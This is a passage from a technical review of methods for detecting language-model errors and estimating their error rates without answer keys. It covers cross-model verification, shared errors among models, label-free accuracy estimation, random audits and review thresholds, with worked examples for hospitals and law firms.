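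Suppose the first model wrongly answers "KRAS G12D" in three tokens and gives each a probability of 0.9. Its own perplexity is 1.11, which looks safe. If the verifier gives the first two tokens 0.9 but the last only 0.05, the cross-model perplexity is 2.91.

Cross-model entropy comes from the same pass. It is the average, over the positions in the answer, of the entropy of the verifier's predictions:

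cross-model entropy = −(1/n) Σ Σ p_verifier log p_verifier

where the inner sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the outer one over positions. It depends on how unsure the verifier is, whichever token the first model chose. If the verifier gives "C" 0.95 and "D" 0.05 at the last position, its entropy there is only 0.20, because it strongly favours a different answer. If it spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens including "D", the entropy is 3.00. The cross-model perplexity is the same in both cases.

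Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The verifier was always at least as accurate as the model it checked. The table shows the mean AUROC over 14 or 15 pairs.

| Question set | Model's own entropy | Model's own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice in 57 subjects) | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
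| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |
| TriviaQA with passages | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA without passages | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |

The verifier helped most on MMLU. On GSM8K, where the models wrote out their working, all four signals were weak. On TriviaQA, the first model's signals were often better than the verifier's. When Qwen2.5 7B checked Llama 3 8B's answers to questions with passages, cross-model perplexity scored 0.772, while Llama's own perplexity scored 0.885. When Qwen checked Mistral 7B, cross-model perplexity scored 0.421, which is worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. Qwen and Mistral were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana suggest that a verifier adds little when both models have the same gaps in their knowledge. Cross-model perplexity can also be high for a correct answer that the verifier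 would have worded differently.

On MMLU, the gap in accuracy between the verifier and the model it checks did not predict how well cross-model perplexity worked (rank correlation 0.12). On TriviaQA, it worked better when the gap was larger (0.63). Gorbett and Jana conclude that for questions like MMLU's, a verifier of the same size from a different model family is enough.

Their results for models of similar size support this only weakly. In the six MMLU pairs where both models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.74, against 0.64 for the first model's own entropy. But the whole advantage comes from the two pairs in which OLMo 3 7B wrote the answers. In the other four, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.69 and the first model's entropy 0.70.

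A law firm that uses a closed model can run a small open verifier itself, because this method needs only the text of the answer.

### Comparing the models' answers

A simpler check is to have the verifier answer the question too and see whether the two answers match. Gorbett and Jana tested this on pairs of models whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points. Its AUROC was 0.76 on MMLU, 0.78 and 0.79 on the two versions of TriviaQA, and 0.90 on GSM8K. It beat cross-model perplexity on all four. It takes more compute because the verifier has to write an answer, although on multiple-choice questions that answer can be a single token.

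The score on GSM8K was high partly because some of the verifiers were good at the problems. Qwen2.5 7B solved 90% of them, so its answers were close to an answer key. An organisation that can afford to run such a verifier on every question might do better to use the verifier's answers instead.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare several answers from several models. They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is the variation among one model's own answers. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) is doubt about whether it is the right model to ask, which they estimate from its disagreement with other models. The similarity between two answers is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and the formulas are:

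AU = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

TU = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the other models' answers

EU = TU − AU

The researchers present total uncertainty (TU) as the sum of two signals, AU and EU. If a model always gives the same answer, its AU is 0. If the average similarity between that answer and the other models' answers is 0.6, EU and TU are both 0.4. If the model's answers vary, with an average similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.6 to the other models' answers, AU and EU are both 0.2 and TU is still 0.4. The model's own inconsistency cancels out in the sum, so TU is the average distance between its answers and those of the other models.

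The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Hamidieh told MIT News that using models from different companies worked better than more complex ways of choosing them. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers calculated AU from ten answers by one model and TU from two answers by each of the five. The table gives the average AUROC over the five models for six of the ten tasks.

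| Task | Own inconsistency (AU) | Total (TU) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine documents) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| German–English translation | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The gains on CoQA and translation are less certain than they look, because each AUROC depends on only three to nine wrong answers. The researchers used 100 prompts per task, and the models got 91–97% of them right. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, TU had an AUROC of 0.70 for GPT-4o, against 0.59 for AU. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the figures were 0.58 and 0.53, so even TU predicted errors only weakly.

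Adding other models can also make the score worse. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five on GSM8K, and its AUROC there fell from 0.73 with AU to 0.63 with TU. When a less accurate model disagrees with a more accurate one, the less accurate model is often wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gain on TruthfulQA to questions with many valid answers. Misconceptions that the five models share could also explain it.

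Embeddings may also be too coarse for some medical and legal answers. Two sentences that are identical except that one has "G12C" where the other has "G12D" will probably have a similarity close to 1, so the program would treat a disagreement about the drug's target as agreement. Comparing the answers by entailment, as in semantic entropy, would be safer if the entailment model can distinguish such answers.

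### Asking a model to judge the answer

Users can also ask the verifier whether an answer is correct. Gorbett and Jana tried this with their small verifiers and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.53 on MMLU and TriviaQA, which is barely better than guessing, and 0.60 on GSM8K. The verifiers answered immediately, so a stronger model that reasons first may do better.

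Stronger judges are still biased towards models similar to themselves, which matters for error detection. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' free-text answers to thousands of difficult questions. The judges were not shown the correct answers. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice versions right and the smaller Qwen only 41%.

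All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's marks was 0.35 to 0.65. The bias extended to models from other families, so choosing a judge from another company does not necessarily remove it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show how such a bias can arise without any preference for a particular style. They used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it had made the same mistake, and a correct answer as wrong when its own answer was wrong. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A hospital that used such a judge to check another model would miss any error that both models made.

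### How often models make the same mistakes

A verifier can only reveal errors it does not share. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured the overlap among 71 models that answered the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the three wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

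These results are compatible with the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found, because the two studies counted different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, and a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers to choose from. Tan and colleagues counted every question on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those that Llama got right.

Comparing errors fairly requires some adjustment, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel and colleagues measure similarity as

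κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

where expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. On questions with four options, two models that are each 80% accurate would agree 65% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3). If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their final choices. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

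Newer models share errors too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 71%. The rate expected by chance was 38%, given how often each model's wrong answers fell on each letter. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on six of the 12 questions they both missed, too few to rule out chance. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, in which case two correct models would be counted as sharing an error.

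*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so every model can fail on the same questions even when correlations between pairs are low. Choosing among the models' answers can't help on those questions, but comparing the answers can still reveal an error if the models give different wrong answers.

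The amount of overlap varies widely between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks, and an average of 0.90 among a group of other leading models. A pair that works well on one kind of question may therefore work poorly on another.

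### Choosing a different family, or more verifiers

Choosing a verifier from another family is the usual remedy for shared errors, and Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how much it can achieve. Suppose two models judge whether claims are true, and they wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false ones. The share of false claims that both accept is

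false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

The correlations in this example are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families, using one type of probe on 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Actual false agreement with this probe was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair matters far more than whether the models come from the same family. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation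 of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models' errors on numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59, and that models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike.

Adding more verifiers helps less than their number suggests. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth about

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. By the same formula, a hundred such judges would be worth only 2.5. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, where independent judges would be expected to produce less than one.

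### Finding shared errors without labels

Gorbett and colleagues also showed how to prove that two models share some errors without knowing the right answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and ask both models about each claim separately. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. The researchers call the proportion of pairs on which this happens the consistency floor, and it is a lower limit on false agreement.

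The lower limit can be far below the true number of shared errors. Suppose that in 100 pairs, both models accept the false claim ten times, and in six of those cases both also accept the true one. The test finds the six contradictions but misses the other four shared errors. If both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers look the same as confident agreement on the truth.

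On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text output were false, but without labels the test could prove only that 2–11% were false. Half of the claims in these tests were false by design, so a smaller share of accepted claims should be false for a model that is usually right. A hospital could apply the test by asking two models whether a drug is safe in pregnancy and, separately, whether it is unsafe. If both models answer yes to both questions, their agreement on that drug is no evidence that either answer is right. Even if their answers are consistent, both models may still be wrong in the same way.

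## Estimating how often a model is wrong without an answer key

A score for each answer helps a reviewer decide what to read first. A hospital or law firm that uses a model every day also needs to know what share of the model's answers are wrong and whether that share is rising. Since the 1970s, statisticians have estimated error rates without an answer key by comparing several sources that answer the same questions. Sources that are usually right must usually agree, but they can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

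### Accuracy from agreement rates

Suppose three models, A, B and C, answer the same few thousand yes/no questions, such as whether a discharge letter mentions an allergy. Nobody knows the right answers, but a program can count how often each pair of models agrees. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are pᵢ and pⱼ and their errors are independent, they agree at the rate

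a = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

which rearranges to

2a − 1 = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)

Three models form three pairs, so there are three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two equations that contain A and dividing by the third gives

(2p_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64

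so 2p_A − 1 is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 0.9. Putting this back into the first two equations gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which fit the data equally well. Models with accuracies of 0.1 and 0.2 would both be right on 2% of the questions and both wrong on 72%, so they would also agree on 74%. Reversing the answer key swaps right and wrong answers without changing how often the models agree, so choosing between the two sets of accuracies requires assuming that the models are right more often than not.

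For routine questions, it is usually safe to assume that a model judging answers will accept right ones more often than wrong ones, but this assumption can fail on hard questions. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers to reasoning problems were correct. On the harder of two test sets, without reference answers, all seven accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones.

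### What shared errors do to the estimate

If A and B are both wrong on 6% of the questions, instead of the 2% expected from independent errors, they agree on 82% of the questions even though their accuracies have not changed. The equations then give different results. The last column shows the results if both models in every pair are wrong on four percentage points more of the questions than independence predicts.

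| Model | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if A and B share errors | Estimate if all pairs share errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

When only A and B share errors, A's estimated error rate is 4%, but its true rate is 10%. The correlation between their errors is 0.33, below the average of 0.39 that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured among language models.

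Adding models does not necessarily help. Suppose all the models have learned the same misconceptions, which affect 10% of the questions, and otherwise err independently. The equations then estimate how often each model gives the shared answer, treating the misconceptions as correct. The original agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62% would fit three such models with true accuracies of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66. Even a tenth model with the same misconceptions would fit the pattern, so adding it would not reveal the error.

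Gorbett and colleagues prove a related result for their test with pairs of opposite claims. Without some assumption about which claims are true, the only guaranteed upper limit on how often two models share an error is how often both accept the same claim, because they could be wrong every time they do. In tests of the models' text output on four datasets, the median upper limit was between 71% and 94%, while the median actual rate of shared errors was between 2% and 33%.

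Sometimes the equations give an impossible result, such as an accuracy above 1, which shows that the errors were not independent. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that every accuracy on a finite set of questions is a ratio of whole numbers, so even a square root that does not simplify to such a ratio is a sign of failure. This is correct, but chance alone would produce such roots in most samples, so they don't show how wrong the estimate is.

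### From patient records to ensembles

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records. Their method estimates how often each observer is wrong when nobody knows the patient's true answer, and it allows more than two possible answers. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) applies the same algorithm to classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into categories. It starts from a rough guess, such as the majority answer to each question, and repeats two steps until the results settle:

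1. Use the current error rates to calculate how probable each possible true answer is for each question.
2. Treat those probabilities as labels, and recalculate each classifier's error rates and how common each answer is.

The first step also gives a probability for each individual answer. For example, models A, B and C might have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on questions where yes and no are equally often correct. If A answers yes and the other two answer no, the probability that yes is correct is 49%, whereas a majority vote would give no without showing how close the two answers are. The method estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can represent a model that misses allergies more often than it invents them. It still assumes that the models' errors are independent of one another among questions with the same true answer.

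A single classifier is enough if researchers already know how common each answer is. Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, give medical diagnosis as an example, because the frequency of a disease is often known. For a yes/no diagnosis, their formula amounts to

accuracy = (1 − true share of yes − model's share of yes) ÷ (1 − 2 × true share of yes)

If 20% of patients have the disease and the model diagnoses it in 26%, the estimated accuracy is 0.54 ÷ 0.6, or 90%. The formula assumes the model is equally likely to err on sick and healthy patients. A model that misses half of the sick patients and wrongly diagnoses 20% of the healthy ones would also diagnose the disease in 26% of patients, but its accuracy would be 74%. Donmez and colleagues prove that data from two hospitals with different disease rates can resolve this ambiguity, provided the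 model's two error rates are the same in both. The formula also fails when exactly half of the patients have the disease, because it then divides by zero.

Donmez and colleagues tested their methods on classifiers trained on reviews of one type of product and then used to judge reviews of another. When they estimated each classifier's accuracy separately, the estimates were off by an average of 0.04 to 0.08. Joint estimates, which should have been more precise, were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.10 because the classifiers' mistakes were not independent.

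Later methods compare larger groups of classifiers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) uses the covariances between pairs of yes/no classifiers. Each covariance is the product of two numbers, one for each classifier, as in the agreement formula. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, came within a few percent of the true accuracy on two datasets. In 2017, Platanios and colleagues added logical rules, such as that two categories are mutually exclusive, and reported similar precision on four datasets.

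In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) train an ensemble, a group of models built for the same task, to disagree with the main model where it is wrong. Their method marks the cases where most of the ensemble disagrees with the main model, temporarily labels them with the ensemble's answer, and trains a new ensemble partly on those labels. After several rounds, the share of unmarked cases is the estimated accuracy. Across 59 image and sentiment tasks, this gave better estimates than earlier methods.

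The same paper shows exactly when agreement overstates accuracy. For yes/no questions and a single checking model, Chen and colleagues derive

accuracy − agreement = checking model's error rate − 2 × rate at which both are wrong

If the checking model is wrong on 10% of the questions and the main model shares half of those errors, the rate at which the two models agree equals the main model's accuracy. If the main model shares four-fifths of those errors, the agreement rate is six percentage points higher than its accuracy. The estimate can therefore be accurate even when the checking model is poor, as long as the main model shares about half of the checker's errors, but confirming this requires labels.

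### Tests on language models

Zhang and Martinez used 52,500 judgements from their seven models to test whether ten answers from one language model can be treated as ten separate sources. On the easier test set, ten judgements of the same item held only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A method in the style of Dawid and Skene treated this consistency as evidence of accuracy. It underestimated the total error rate (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the true value.

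Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between judgements. On the easier set, the new intervals contained the true false acceptance rate in 90% of cases, but their average width was 0.53. An interval that wide, such as 10% to 63%, gives a hospital little to act on.

Du, Advani and colleagues (2023) ran an earlier test, reported in *Effective Proxy for Human Labeling*, on programs that extract key phrases from customer comments in ten languages. They trained four copies of XLM-R, a small multilingual model, with different random seeds and measured how often the copies extracted the same phrases. By a known theorem, disagreement between two such copies equals their error rate on average if the ensemble is well calibrated. Du and colleagues also used labelled results from nine languages to fit a line relating agreement to F1, the quality measure they were trying to predict,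 then applied that line to the tenth.

For XLM-R, the predictions were off by 0.025 on average. For a version of GPT-3, they were off by 0.021 when the test covered only European languages, but by 0.129 when it included Asian ones. In Japanese, the predicted F1 was 0.448 and the true F1 was 0.160. A company that relied on that prediction would have launched a system that hardly worked in Japanese, the kind of unfamiliar setting where it most needed an estimate. Estimates that used GPT-4's answers as the answer key were often worse, with errors of up to 0.31 for XLM-R.

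Ranking where a model does better or worse is a more modest goal than estimating its error rate. A hospital, for example, might only want to know in which departments a model does worst. *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models that classified tweets from 15 American cities as offensive or not, and reviews from 15 product categories by sentiment. A second model was given labelled examples of the classifier's right and wrong answers from one city or category, and predicted which answers would be wrong in the others. The researchers ranked the cities or categories by the predicted share of right answers and compared this with the true ranking using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

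| Model that predicts errors | 15 cities | 15 product categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| RoBERTa | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.31 | −0.14 |
| Linear model | 0.13 | 0.35 |

Rammouz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how widely the true accuracies varied. The accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.028 across cities but only 0.015 across product categories, so small errors in the estimates were enough to change the order. When the researchers artificially widened the gaps, the correlation rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Rankings are therefore most reliable when the differences are large, which is also when they matter most. Choosing the error predictor is a harder problem, because the best one for cities was useless for products, and discovering this required labels from the new categories.

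### SUDO, a method for clinical AI

Kiyasseh and colleagues developed SUDO, short for pseudo-label discrepancy, for hospitals that deploy a classifier on patients who differ from those in its training data. Kiyasseh, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, describe five steps. For a system that reads oncology notes and predicts whether a patient's general condition is good or poor, they work as follows:

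1. The system gives each new note a probability that the patient's condition is poor.
2. A program divides the notes into intervals by probability, for example 0–0.1 and 0.1–0.2.
3. It takes a sample from one interval, temporarily labels every note "good", and adds an equal number of older notes that are known to be "poor".
4. It trains a new classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. It tests that classifier on older notes with known labels.

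The program then repeats steps 3 to 5 with the temporary label "poor" and older notes known to be "good". The difference between the two classifiers' results is the SUDO score. If one classifier does much better than the other, its temporary label was probably right for most of the sample. If they do about equally well, the interval probably contains a mixture of good and poor, and the system's predictions there are unreliable.

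Kiyasseh and colleagues tested whether the score tracked the true share of positive cases across the intervals. They first used 656 skin images and two systems that performed worse on these images than on their original data. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.56 for one system and from 0.92 to 0.67 for the other. The correlations were 0.84 and 0.76 in absolute value, although a figure caption gives the first as 0.94. The correlation was 0.79 on 85,054 images of lymph node tissue from a hospital not included in the training data, and 0.95 on labelled oncology notes.

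Kiyasseh and colleagues used patient survival as an indirect check on SUDO's results for oncology notes without labels. SUDO identified 12,603 notes as reliably "good", 552 as reliably "poor" and 3,729 as uncertain. Median survival was 1.87 years in the "good" group and 0.68 years in the "poor" group, a difference in the expected direction. Survival is a useful check because it does not depend on any model's output, but it is also affected by much besides a patient's general condition.

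SUDO doesn't need labels for the new patients, but it does need accurately labelled older cases for training and testing. In a simulation, reversing half of the test labels reduced the correlation from 0.99 to 0.33. SUDO assesses groups of predictions, so it can't identify which individual ones are wrong. The high correlations show that it can rank the intervals, usually only ten of them, but not that it can estimate an error rate. It would be difficult to apply to a chatbot because it needs a fixed set of categories and a probability for each case.

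### Checking the estimate with a random audit

All of these estimates depend on an assumption that unlabelled data can't confirm. Experts can check an estimate by grading a random sample of the model's answers. The sample must come from all the answers, including those an error detector marked as safe, and the experts should not see the detector's scores. Answers that users complained about are useful for finding faults but would give a misleading error rate.

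The number of answers to grade depends on the expected error rate p and the acceptable margin m. For 95% confidence, the usual approximation is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

With an expected error rate of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, the sample size n is 3.8416 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0009, or 385 after rounding up.

| Expected error rate | Margin of ±3 points | Margin of ±2 points | Margin of ±1 point |
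|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 457 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 385 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 20% | 683 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

These figures are almost the same whether the system gave a hundred thousand answers or ten million. At $500 an hour and ten minutes per answer, grading 385 answers would cost about $32,000. Halving the margin of error would quadruple the cost.

Finding out that an estimate is badly wrong can take far fewer labels. In the example where A and B share errors, the agreement rates gave an estimated error rate of 4% for A. If experts graded 100 of A's answers and found ten errors, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 6% to 17%, which excludes 4%. The formula above becomes unreliable when errors are rare. But if experts find no errors in n answers, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 correct answers would put it below about 1%.

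Organisations may be tempted to let a language model grade a larger sample and then correct for its mistakes. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of automatic grading, makes such a correction by assuming that the grader's mistakes have nothing to do with whether the graded model agrees with it. For right-or-wrong labels this amounts to

corrected accuracy = A × r + (1 − A)(1 − r)

where A is the accuracy according to the grader and r is the rate at which the grader agrees with people. If A is 90% and r is 95%, the corrected accuracy is 86%. If the graded model agreed with the grader every time the grader was wrong, the true figure would be 85%, so shared errors do little damage here. With a grader that agrees with people only 80% of the time, the corrected figure would be 74% and the true one could be as low as 70%.

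Studies can also make small labelled samples seem more useful than they would be in practice. Zhang and Martinez report that labelling 10% of their items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.12 to 0.03, in the settings where models accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. But they chose the labelled items to match the full set's proportions of right and wrong answers almost exactly, which requires already knowing the answers, and they acknowledge that this overstates the benefit. Ten per cent of their larger set is only 15 items, and the share of correct answers in a random sample of that size would have a standard error of about 0.13.

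An audit measures the error rate for one version of a model and one mix of questions. Between audits, a hospital or firm can track agreement rates with little effort, because a sudden fall means that at least one model or the questions have changed. A steady rate can still hide new errors, since two models that start making the same error will continue to agree. The hospital or firm should therefore repeat the audit at fixed intervals and after every change of model, even if the agreement rates have not moved.

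## Turning an error score into a decision

An error score is useful only if it changes what happens to the answer. The simplest response to a high score is to withhold the answer, but users then lose correct answers that the detector flagged by mistake. Showing the answer with a warning avoids that loss but leaves the user to check it. A program can also search for a source, such as a clinical guideline or a statute, add the relevant passage to the prompt and have the model answer again. This helps most when the model lacked the knowledge. The new answer also needs its own error score. Another option is to pass the question to a stronger model or to a person. Gorbett and Jana suggest filtering answers first with a score that takes little compute, then running a more resource-intensive check on the ones it selects.

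They tested the score's use in passing questions to a stronger model. A program sends the share c of questions with the highest scores to the stronger model and keeps the weaker model's answers to the rest. If the resulting accuracy is a(c), the recovered share of the gap between the models is

recovered share = (a(c) − weaker model's accuracy) ÷ (stronger model's accuracy − weaker model's accuracy)

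Suppose the models' accuracies are 56% and 72%. If sending half of the questions to the stronger model raises accuracy to 70%, the program has recovered 14 of the 16 points, a share of 0.88. Sending a random half would recover 0.50. Gorbett and Jana average this share over all values of c and write that random selection scores 0, but by their formula it scores 0.5. On MMLU, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.803 and the weaker model's own entropy 0.546, so entropy was barely better than choosing at random. On GSM8K, cross-model perplexity beat entropy for 14 of 15 pairs, though sometimes by very little. When Qwen2.5 7B checked a model with half a billion parameters, cross-model perplexity scored 0.537 and entropy 0.527. The small model got 76% of those problems wrong, so most of them needed the stronger model.

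### Ten thousand answers

Suppose a hospital's model gives 10,000 answers, of which 5% are wrong. A detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. The hospital sends every flagged answer to a reviewer and releases the rest. The middle column of the table shows the result.

The last column shows the case where 40% of the errors are self-consistent and the detector can't distinguish them from right answers, so it flags 20% of each. It catches 40 of the 200 self-consistent errors and 210 of the other 300.

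| | Detector catches 70% of all errors | 40% of errors are self-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 350 | 250 |
| Right answers flagged | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| All flags | 2,250 | 2,150 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 16% | 12% |
| Answers released | 7,750 | 7,850 |
| Wrong answers released | 150 | 250 |
| Residual error rate | 1.9% | 3.2% |

The residual error rate rises by almost two-thirds, but the number of flags hardly changes, so the hospital would not notice the rise from the length of the review queue. It would have to check some of the released answers, as in a random expert audit. Of the 250 missed errors, 160 are self-consistent.

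### Why AUROC doesn't settle whether a tool is safe

AUROC, the chance that a wrong answer scores higher than a right one, takes no account of where the hospital sets its threshold. If a detector gives only a flag or no flag, and ties count as half, its AUROC is

AUROC = (1 + share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged) ÷ 2

This table uses the same 10,000 answers. All three detectors in it have an AUROC of 0.75, including the one that flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones.

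| Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | All flags | Wrong answers released | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 250 | 250 | 2.6% |
| 70% | 20% | 2,250 | 150 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 50% | 5,250 | 0 | 0% |

A firm with one part-time reviewer could use only the detector in the top row. A hospital that needs to catch every error would want the one in the bottom row and would have to pay for more than 5,000 reviews.

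The residual error rate also depends on how often the model is wrong overall. If 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones are flagged, the residual error rate is 0.4% when the model gets 1% of its answers wrong, and 8.6% when it gets 20% wrong. The AUROC is 0.75 in both cases.

### Setting a threshold

The easiest way to choose a threshold is to start from the number of answers reviewers can check. At ten minutes each, 2,250 flagged answers would take 375 hours to review. If the hospital can manage only 1,000 reviews per 10,000 answers, it can flag the 10% of answers with the highest scores, using last month's scores to set the cut-off. This method needs no labels, but it doesn't estimate how many of the other 9,000 answers are wrong.

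Some scores take too few values to allow such a precise choice. Count-based semantic entropy with ten samples can take at most 42 values, so many answers may tie at the cut-off. The hospital also has to decide what to do when the questions get harder. Keeping the cut-off fixed will flag more answers than the reviewers can handle, while flagging a fixed share of answers will let more errors through.

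The hospital needs labels to check that the residual error rate is below a target. If the target is 2%, experts might grade 300 randomly chosen answers with scores below a proposed threshold and find one error. If the true residual rate were 2%, a sample of this size would contain one error or none only 1.7% of the time, so the hospital can reject a rate of 2% or more at the usual 5% level. With two errors the figure would be 6.0%, and the threshold would fail the test.

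This test is strict when the sample is small. A threshold with a true residual rate of 1%, half the target, would pass only about one time in five. With 1,000 graded answers, the test allows up to 12 errors, and the same threshold would pass about four times in five.

Trying several thresholds and keeping one that passes makes a lucky result more likely. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) corrects for this with a framework called Learn Then Test. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the target, and it keeps only the thresholds for which the labelled data reject that hypothesis after a correction for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of a false pass by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each must pass at 0.5%. One error in 300 answers is then too many, because a threshold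 with an error rate at the target would do at least that well 1.7% of the time. No errors would be good enough, because the chance of that is only 0.2%.

Sometimes no threshold meets the target error rate. Suppose 200 self-consistent errors and 5,000 right answers all have a semantic entropy of zero. Any threshold that releases these answers releases all 5,200, with an error rate of at least 3.8%, so the hospital can't meet a 2% target unless it withholds everything. Quach and colleagues recommend rejecting the task in that situation or falling back on a trivial solution, such as listing every possible answer.

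### Conformal prediction

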